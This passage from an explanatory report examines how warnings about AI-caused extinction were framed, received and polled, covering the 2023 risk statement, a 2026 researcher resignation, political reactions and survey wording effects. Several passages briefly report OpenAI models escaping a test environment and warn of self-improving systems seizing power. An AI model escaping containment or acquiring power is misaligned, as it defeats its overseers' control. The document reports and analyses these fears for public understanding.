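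The sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* does not explain how AI would cause extinction. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he had kept it short to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or the remedies. He said a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. People with different views of the risk signed it, including Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later described the accumulative route to catastrophe, and others who expect an abrupt takeover.

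*Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Hendrycks sent CBS a list of possible routes from AI to extinction, including AI-designed biological weapons. In the press release, he also named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks. But anyone who saw only the one-sentence statement had to imagine how AI might cause extinction.

Besides reaching the public, the statement's organisers hoped to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the danger seriously, so that others would find it easier to speak up. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. By that standard, it succeeded the day it was published, whatever its effect on public opinion.

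### The book and the superintelligence statement of 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gives the explanation that the one-sentence statement left out. They also removed most of the hedging, writing of the prediction in their title, "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

Campaigners disagree about whether such bluntness helps. Those who favour gradual progress think a measured tone keeps universities, companies and governments willing to listen. Yudkowsky and Soares' institute thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and might act if somebody put the case plainly. Each side sincerely believes its own message and also thinks that message makes better publicity, so it is hard to separate conviction from tactics.

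That October, the Future of Life Institute returned to a broad list of harms in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The introduction lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment and lost freedoms before "potential human extinction". A reader has to expect extinction to accept the book's conclusion, but needs to object to only one item on the list to sign the statement.

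Almost 65,000 people had signed when the Future of Life Institute wrote its next newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Signers included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who held senior posts under Democratic presidents. Steve Wozniak also signed, ten years after he told an audience in Austin that machines would take good care of people. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, argued from consent rather than the risk of death: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

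### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had quit. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. He explained how this could happen in more detail than the 2023 statement had, though still only in outline. He wrote that future systems would be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources", as quoted in Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman's *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

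His colleagues' replies made the story much bigger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Axios reported both posts in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Zeteo listed nine current and former AI researchers, including Coxon, who had spoken up within 72 hours, and asked, "what took you all so long?"

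Coxon's central claim was about what people inside the companies believe. His colleagues could confirm this with authority by reporting their own fears, but they had less authority on whether those fears are justified, and the posts contained little new evidence on that point. The AI researcher Gary Marcus regards cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks, but told The Next Web that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills every human.

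Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that when researchers give a 10% chance of doom, they can mean that they are very uncertain about something unprecedented. Everyone else heard the figure much as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety say that the next generation of planes had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Sharma's about one million in its first two days. View counts are not counts of individual people, and they depend partly on which posts X promotes, but the difference is still large enough to matter.

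Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument explains it, because more senior people had made the same argument before. He points instead to a change in the audience. In early 2026, American opinion turned against data centres, which house the computers that run AI. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who already resented the industry may have been more willing to share a warning about it.

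He also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible as more people repeat it, so still more people repeat it. This can happen to true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence either way about whether he was right. Both explanations are plausible but hard to test on a single post. Hubinger's endorsement, and the news in July that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment, could also account for much of the difference.

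### How politicians used the warnings

Politicians who wanted limits on AI quickly took up the warning. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, was already preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development.

Others used the episode against its source. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". The Pentagon was then in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. Sacks, who had earlier dismissed such fears as the product of a plot, demanded that Anthropic postpone its planned share sale until somebody investigated the whistleblower's claims.

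Trump changed his tone more than once. Mitchell's *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (2026) reports that in July, after the escape at OpenAI, he told a reporter "We're looking at controls", though he worried about falling behind China. On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social, his own network, "I am the Hoax Buster", and explained that the hoax was that AI would destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) notes that he compared these fears to warnings about climate change. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he also called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy".

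Trump responded to the version of the scenario closest to a film, robots marching into cities, which Coxon and Hubinger had not predicted. This let him dismiss the danger without discussing self-improving software or whether anyone has a plan to control it.

Two weeks later he appeared before the press with AI executives, including Amodei, after a White House meeting. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He had stopped treating the danger as imaginary, but he did not accept the kind of rules that Sanders wanted.

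The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, focused instead on loss of human control. On 30 November he called on all countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI, and warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. His office published the call under the title *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A listener can accept his argument without believing that anyone will die. His proposal would also rule out a benevolent machine ruler, which a campaign against extinction alone would not.

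### The charge that extinction talk is a sales pitch

Critics have argued since 2023 that talk of extinction serves the companies that build AI. They disagree about how it does so.

Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, treats warnings of extinction as advertising for AI. He argues that investors have put enormous sums into AI and need to believe it is extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human species. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. On his account, the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, so a speaker's sincerity does not answer the criticism.

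Other critics focus on regulation. In June 2023 the editors of the scientific journal *Nature* wrote that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". By 2026, Axios was reporting nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to invite regulation that only large, established companies could cope with. The two complaints are compatible, because a company might welcome licences for future systems and resist liability for present ones. But critics who do not specify which rules they mean can claim that any regulatory outcome confirms their view.

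The science writer Philip Ball's main objection, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, is that reporters covering Coxon's posts assumed that the people who make a technology must know best where it leads. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that companies' talk of existential risk draws regulators' attention to imaginary dangers and away from harm that AI already does.

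AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* looks for the strategy's effect in government documents. Its examples from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 do not list societal collapse among AI's risks. By September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the language of existential risk. This is good evidence that the idea had reached policymakers, but weaker evidence that the industry had spread it to them for its own benefit, because ChatGPT also came out between 2021 and 2023 and changed many people's estimates of what AI could do.

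In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, AI researcher Isabelle Kohout (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't assume anyone is lying. She suggests that many company leaders fear superintelligence in their rivals' hands and trust themselves to build it well. If they also think somebody is bound to build it, both the fear and the trust give them a reason to hurry. She thinks both attitudes come from one ideology centred on creating superintelligence.

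### Huw Price's reply to *Nature*

The *Nature* editors called warnings about existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's trick for diverting attention. The philosopher Huw Price replied to the editors in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its rockets fail, but officials at NASA, the US space agency, openly scorned the warning, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers estimated the real rate was nearer one in 100.

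Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide to acceptable risk for AI. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or around one accident per 10 million flights. He considers that rate a very crude upper limit for a technology that might threaten the species. Hubinger's estimate of 10% is a million times higher. Even if his estimate were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still be 1,000 times above the limit. Dismissing the danger therefore requires extraordinary confidence, and Price thinks the *Nature* editors could not have had the expertise to justify it.

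This rule would let anyone block anything by inventing an outcome so terrible that even a tiny probability of it matters. Price replies that decision-makers should rely on experts to tell serious dangers from invented ones, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. His reply is effective against *Nature*, whose editors dismissed the warnings of leading scientists without comparable expertise on the other side, but less effective against Ball and Bender, who dispute that building AI makes someone an expert on whether it will kill everyone.

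Price also rejects the choice between present and future dangers, since good regulation has to deal with both. He expects decision-makers to hear many attacks on the character and motives of people who give warnings, and argues that they should disregard these attacks unless the criticism affects the credibility of the advice. A financial interest may well affect credibility, which is a reason to compare the warning with what people without that interest say, but it does not show that the warning is false.

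### What the criticism predicts

The evidence is mixed on whether people with something to sell talk about extinction more than others do, as they should if such talk were mainly a sales tactic. Altman and Amodei signed the 2023 statement, and Anthropic's staff backed Coxon weeks before a planned share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. But many university researchers also signed, and Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build the product. Huang has as much to gain from enthusiasm about AI as anyone, yet he calls the fears science fiction.

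Coxon's finances mostly count against the charge. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. However, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he still holds shares in OpenAI. The colleagues who supported him and kept their jobs did not make the same sacrifice.

If presenting AI as a menace helped to sell it, that message should also appear in advertisements. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with AI shown organising book clubs and helping to write children's fan letters. So companies seem to prefer to present AI to customers as helpful rather than menacing. Serazio could answer that the menace impresses investors instead. He points out that investment grew by hundreds of billions of dollars after the pause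 letter, but AI systems also became far more capable in those years, which would have attracted money without any warnings.

Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that the risks warranted government intervention, but Zeteo reports that OpenAI now spends millions lobbying against stricter rules. That fits the suspicion that the warnings are partly for show, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the staff who warn and the lobbyists who resist regulation want different things. The bills that followed Coxon's post don't fit the criticism well. A ban on superintelligence would stop the biggest companies from doing what they say they most want to do, and Sacks's demand would have delayed Anthropic's share sale.

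None of this refutes Serazio, because he makes no claim about motives. His account implies that people who hear that AI might kill everyone should then think it is more capable, and perhaps more worth buying or investing in. A survey experiment could test this by showing readers either an extinction warning or a warning about some other harm, then asking how capable they think AI is and how much they would pay for it.

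## How the wording of a question changes the level of concern reported

In a poll that Public First ran for Politico in mid-September 2026, 26% of Americans called AI leaders' extinction warnings marketing meant to make their products look powerful, while about half thought the leaders believed the warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported these results. But people can think a company head is sincerely frightened and still not trust that person. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot.

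It is harder to say how many people personally worry about extinction. Polls taken between 2023 and 2026 give figures from 4% to 73%. Changes in opinion over those years can't explain the whole gap, because the figures from April 2023 alone range from 4% to 46%.

### Polls that seem to disagree

The 73% comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, in which 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked in the same poll which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

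Someone campaigning about loss of control could accurately quote the first result, and someone who thinks the real danger is criminals and governments could accurately quote the second. But respondents to the second question had to choose, so those who picked human misuse may also worry about agents. Many probably do, because CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

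In the Politico poll, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The Express Tribune describes this as "about two-thirds" seeing at least a moderate risk. The three figures add up to 63%, or at most 64.5% before rounding.

Some headlines changed the result further by reporting a judgement about risk as an emotion. Common Dreams (2026) used the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, and Landymore (2026) used *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Someone who sees a moderate risk that AI will eventually destroy humanity isn't necessarily terrified, and there is a majority only if people who answered "moderate" are counted.

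The contrast was even sharper in 2023. That April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, and about 4% picked AI. In a separate poll by the same organisation that year, 59% of respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement.

The table adds results from the polling company YouGov, which asked about concern in 2023, and from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which listed more causes. It also includes a voter poll reported by Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, and a question in Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that does not mention AI. Words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own.

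| Question | Date and sample | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How concerned are you that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival"? | September 2026, US adults | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | July 2023, 1,001 US voters | 70% agree | Collected by Kestin and Soares |
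| How large is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults | 63% moderate or higher | The Express Tribune |
| Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | September 2026, US adults | Most do | CBS News |
| How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | April 2023, 20,810 US adults | 46% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
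| List three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years" | Latest wave, 2026, 300 US adults | 34% name AI | Existential Risk Observatory |
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | 27% likely | Jain |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 50 years? | April 2023, 2,444 US adults | 22% moderately likely or more | Rethink Priorities |
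| Which causes are "most likely to cause human extinction"? Choose up to three | 14–16 August 2025, 1,128 US adult citizens | 16% choose robots or AI | YouGov |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 10 years? | April 2023, 2,444 US adults | 9% moderately likely or more | Rethink Priorities |
| Which one cause of extinction is likeliest? | April 2023, 2,444 US adults | 4% choose AI | Rethink Priorities |

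### Whether the question mentions AI

A question that names AI reminds people of a danger they may not have had in mind. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, avoids this by asking people to list three possible causes of human extinction, from most to least probable. It counts anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" as aware of the risk, but not someone who writes only "technology".

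The share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest wave, in 2026. With 300 people in a sample, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the latest rise of ten points probably isn't. If the samples were random, it would be compatible with a true rise of about 3 to 17 points.

But the samples weren't random. Participants came from Prolific, whose members may follow AI news more closely than other people. The observatory also admits that some participants don't take its questions seriously, and that the 34% means little by itself. The change over time is more informative than the level, because the question and the recruitment method stayed the same.

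"Aware" also doesn't quite describe what the question measures. Someone who knows every argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but considers nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more probable could count as unaware.

In 2025, a smaller share of people chose AI from a list than named it unprompted. In August, 16% picked it from the 11 causes in the YouGov survey, while in December 24% wrote it down for the observatory without a list. The samples and dates differ, and the observatory's limit of 100 years may rule out some slower or rarer disasters. A list also reminds people of other causes. In the YouGov survey, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% a meteor or asteroid. Few people would think of an asteroid unaided, but anyone who picks it from a list has one fewer of their three choices left for AI.

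So a prompt raises the figure most when AI is the only danger mentioned, as it is in most questions about concern.

### Being concerned and thinking it likely

Rethink Priorities points out that respondents could take "How concerned are you?" to mean how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel about it, or some mixture of these. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned, because the loss would be great.

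Rethink Priorities separated two meanings of concern by asking one question about likelihood and another about how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. About 72% worried only a little or not at all, while in the same month 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted daily worry better than expecting extinction did. The organisation suggests this is because losing a job is easier to imagine and do something about than extinction.

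The share of people who say they are "concerned" about an issue is a poor measure of how often they think about it in daily life. In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo, YouGov (2025) found 38% of Americans very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned about being able to afford food. Quinnipiac found almost the same figures for human survival, but people probably think about extinction less often than about their grocery bills.

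The time limit in a question about likelihood can also change the answers. An earlier YouGov poll cited by Rethink Priorities set no limit, and 44% called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. When Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years, 22% thought it at least moderately likely, and the figure fell to 9% for the next 10 years. The same people gave the 50-year and 10-year answers on the same scale, but the YouGov poll used a different scale, which may explain some of the drop from 44% to 22%.

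People may also hide what they think, for fear of sounding unhinged or naive. To address this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, double the 9% who said they thought so themselves. The gap could mean that some respondents hid their fears, or just that they were bad at guessing other people's opinions.

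Even people who think extinction is likely rarely treat AI as a priority. In the poll Jain reports, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two, only about 2% did both. Most of the people who ranked AI that high must have had some other reason. The headline's "don't care" goes too far, because a voter who puts prices and health care first may still care a good deal about extinction.

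### What the question and its answers supply

Agreement bias is the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, especially on subjects they have never considered. A pollster can measure it by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 65% of one half agree that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 50% of the other half agree that it should not. The two figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

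The extinction statement is easy to agree with for other reasons too. It lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which nearly everyone accepts as serious, and agreeing with it doesn't require anyone to give up money, jobs or better software. The 59% and 70% who agreed supported making AI risk a priority without saying what should become a lower priority as a result.

Campaign groups' polls often prompt respondents more heavily. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance" to develop nuclear or biological weapons or to blackmail users. Of the 2,000 adults, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The examples would frighten most people, and respondents only had to think dangerous use was possible to say yes. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of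 Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. A person can agree with that and still expect the safeguards to be in place.

The way a poll describes AI can have a similar effect. In early 2023 a Monmouth University poll described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Two or three months later, a Rethink Priorities poll found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description may have brought hostile machines to mind, although the two polls also offered different answer options.

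The choice of answers clearly affects the results of questions about slowing AI down. Politico offered two answers, and 48% said that AI was good enough and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four, including a middle course. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll with a third version of the question, in which 64% said AI was moving too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. All three polls found more support for slower development than for the current pace or a faster one, but a journalist could accurately report the share of Americans who want a halt as about half, using Politico's poll, or under a third, using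 Quinnipiac's.

The AP-NORC poll also shows that questions that invite agreement can be useful when their answers are compared. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That figure means little by itself, since hardly anyone would call human control unimportant. But only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. If the format encourages people to call everything important, it should raise all of these figures, so it can't easily explain a 30-point gap between them.

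Wording doesn't explain every difference between polls. Monmouth found that 55% of Americans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while Rethink Priorities found 70% with a very similar question. YouGov asked about pausing AI research in three ways and found between 58% and 61% support, with 60% for the version that included an argument against a pause. Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral version and found 51%. It attributes the gap to the wording, but it also used a different panel.

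A pollster has to randomise the wording of a question to isolate its effect. The October 2025 YouGov poll did this on an unrelated subject, the demolition of the White House's East Wing to make room for a ballroom. Half the sample read a sentence from President Trump praising the project, and the other half did not. Approval was 26% in both halves. Disapproval was 57% without the quotation and 59% with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

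### The survey of AI researchers

Experts' answers also depend on the question. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half of them put it at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines then said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines left out disempowerment, although some respondents may have been thinking of permanent machine rule in which nobody dies.

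The 5% is the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean for the same wording was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. For example, if nine researchers say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.5%. Both figures are legitimate summaries, but a speaker who presents the mean as what "the average researcher" believes is describing an opinion most of the researchers don't hold.

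Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He objected that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Some questions told respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

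Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't address Dietterich's point about how much thought went into the answers. The survey is therefore better evidence of how worried researchers are than of how large the danger is.

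Who replied may also have affected the result. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven answered. If many sceptics reacted as Dietterich did, the published median is too high. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer requests for extra work from strangers. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those keen to have their voices heard. She also noted that it left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose participants might well have answered differently.

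### Liberals and conservatives

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that similar shares of liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026 the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. An overall rise in concern can therefore hide a large group whose views have hardly changed.

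People in these groups labeled themselves liberal or conservative, and some will have changed their label in three years, so part of the shift could come from changes in who belongs to each group. The parties are similarly divided, at least on how serious the risks are. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

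The gap is much smaller on other questions. In the Politico poll, 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Questions about whether a risk exists at all, or is at least moderate, put mildly and severely worried people in one category, while a question about "very serious" risks separates them.

Asking people to choose among possible causes of extinction even reverses the order of the parties. When YouGov let people choose up to three likely causes in August 2025, 18% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. The main reason is probably that 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, and so had one fewer left for AI. Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in 2023, when it allowed only one choice and 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats picked AI.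 It would be wrong, or at least unsupported, to conclude from these results that Republicans are more afraid of AI.

### Why a rise after a news event doesn't show that a message worked

Politico's pollsters began interviewing five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The 63% result can't by itself show that his warning had an effect, because detecting a rise requires answers to the same question from before 8 September.

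Even with an earlier answer for comparison, too much else was happening to attribute a change in concern to messages about AI. That summer OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, communities were fighting over data centres, and an election was approaching. Trump called the danger a hoax on the second of the poll's three days. An escape might alarm people even if nobody campaigned about it, so a rise in concern could be a response to what AI systems did. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and the summer's incidents, with the media attention they got, may explain the latest increase it found.

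Concern was also rising before the warnings of September 2026. The observatory's figure had risen from 15% to 24% by December 2025. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in the year to March 2026, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. At the end of September, after three weeks of extinction warnings in the news, the share was 53%.

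Pollsters also tend to ask about AI when it is in the news. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* opens by referring to that week's warnings. People polled in such a week are paying the most attention to AI, and some of the rise in worry may disappear once coverage fades. The news can also change what people take a question to mean. After a week of stories about rogue agents, they may take "AI" to mean something quite different from the chatbot that helps with homework.

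A poll that shows no change is no easier to interpret. The 53% might mean that the warnings had no effect on people's expectations for their own lives, or that they alarmed some people while Trump's dismissal and the industry's reassurances calmed others. Everyone in the country saw more or less the same news, so there is no comparison group.

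## How people judge milder outcomes compared with extinction

Pollsters often ask about extinction but seldom about futures in which people survive and machines no longer depend on them. When researchers have asked about people relying on machines, handing decisions to them or no longer working, many respondents have disliked the prospect. It is much less clear how people would weigh any of these outcomes against everyone dying.

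### Hopes and fears in *Scary Robots*

Well before ChatGPT, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people from a UK online panel for *Scary Robots*, weighting the sample to match the national population. They described eight things AI might do, based on a theory that every popular hope about AI contains a matching fear. For example, the hope for ease becomes a fear of obsolescence if machines take over the work that made people necessary, and the hope for dominance through smarter weapons becomes a fear of an uprising against the weapons' owners.

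Respondents saw the descriptions in random order, without being told about the pairs. They rated each one from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited) and rated its likelihood on a similar scale. In the table, scores of 1–3 count as concerned and 8–10 as excited or likely.

| Hope or fear | What AI might do | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ease | Do more everyday tasks when asked | 13% | 29% | 48% |
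| Obsolescence | Make people over-reliant and replace them at work and socially | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Dominance | Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising | Make computers more powerful than people | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation | Please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 51% | 8% | 18% |
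| Immortality | Improve medicine so much that people live forever | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Obsolescence worried slightly more people than uprising did, but this doesn't show that people fear being unneeded more than being killed. Of the eight descriptions, obsolescence was the closest to comfortable dependence, but it combined over-reliance with the loss of jobs, relationships and social life. Cave and colleagues admit that it overlapped with alienation by mistake. The uprising description mentioned only computers becoming "more powerful than us" and didn't say that anyone would be hurt.

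The "perfect friend" scenario was meant to be hopeful, but it worried nearly three times as many people as it excited. Cave and colleagues think respondents saw the drawbacks despite the cheerful description. The "ease" scenario was much more popular, perhaps because people still tell the computers what to do in it. Listeners may therefore notice the dependence in a comfortable future even when a speaker presents it as good news.

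### Ceding control and superintelligence in the Clearer Thinking study

In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies psychology and reasoning, asked 403 people in the United States about 16 concerns. Travis M., in *Study Report*, gives this order, from most to least worrying:

1. Misinformation, including deepfakes
2. Scams and manipulation of individuals
3. Authoritarian control
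4. Job losses
5. Concentration of power
6. Autonomous weapons
7. Ceding more and more control to AIs
8. Ideological bias
9. Plagiarism of human work
10. Bias and discrimination
11. Inequality
12. People secretly using AI
13. Superintelligence
14. Low-quality AI content
15. Relationships with AIs
16. Suffering by AIs themselves

Participants rated each concern once, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned), so there is no separate ranking by likelihood or severity. Ceding control came seventh and superintelligence thirteenth. According to a comment on *What concerns people about AI*, a shorter version of the study posted on the forum LessWrong, the mean score was 3.2 for misinformation and between 2.5 and 2.7 for ceding control. Low-quality content, one place below superintelligence, scored 2.24. Superintelligence therefore scored less than half a point below ceding control,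 and might be almost level with it. Travis M. warns against reading much into the order of neighbouring items whose confidence intervals overlap substantially.

The ratings were also correlated with one another (0.48 on average), so a person who worried more than most about deepfakes probably worried more than most about superintelligence too.

The ranking isn't good evidence that people fear dependence more than extinction, because the two items differ in familiarity as well as outcome. The short definition of superintelligence called it "hypothetical" and said it might shape civilisation in harmful ways, but didn't mention death. Ceding control was described as a process in which AIs run more and more of society, and the longer description began with advertising and video recommendations, which people already know.

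The study came close to testing whether adding extinction to a message raises concern. All 403 participants read short definitions of 16 concerns, and 203 of them, chosen at random, also read a longer description of each. The longer description of superintelligence ended with the possible "end of all life on earth". Longer descriptions raised concern by an average of 0.14 points, which could easily be chance. That average covers all 16 concerns, most of which had nothing to do with extinction, and Travis M. does not give the effect for superintelligence alone. He concludes that extra detail does little to increase concern, though a study of this size could miss a small effect.

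### Dependence on AI in government

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested what happens when someone points out a dependence that people hadn't considered, which a ranking can't show. In their preregistered experiment, 1,198 people in the UK each read three short descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare and bail decisions. Each description was randomly assigned to one of five versions. In the first, human officials did the work. In the second, AI did it and brought benefits. The other three described the same benefits but added a drawback: officials would lose the skills to manage without AI, nobody could properly challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

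Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt people were losing control over government and decisions affecting their lives. The average was 4.14 when they read about human officials, about 4.5 when they read only about the benefits of AI, and 5.43 when they also read a warning about dependence. The share of ratings above the midpoint was 45.4% for human officials and 81.6% with the dependence warning. Trust in government was half a point higher than for human officials when people read only about AI's benefits, but lower than for human officials when they also read about dependence.

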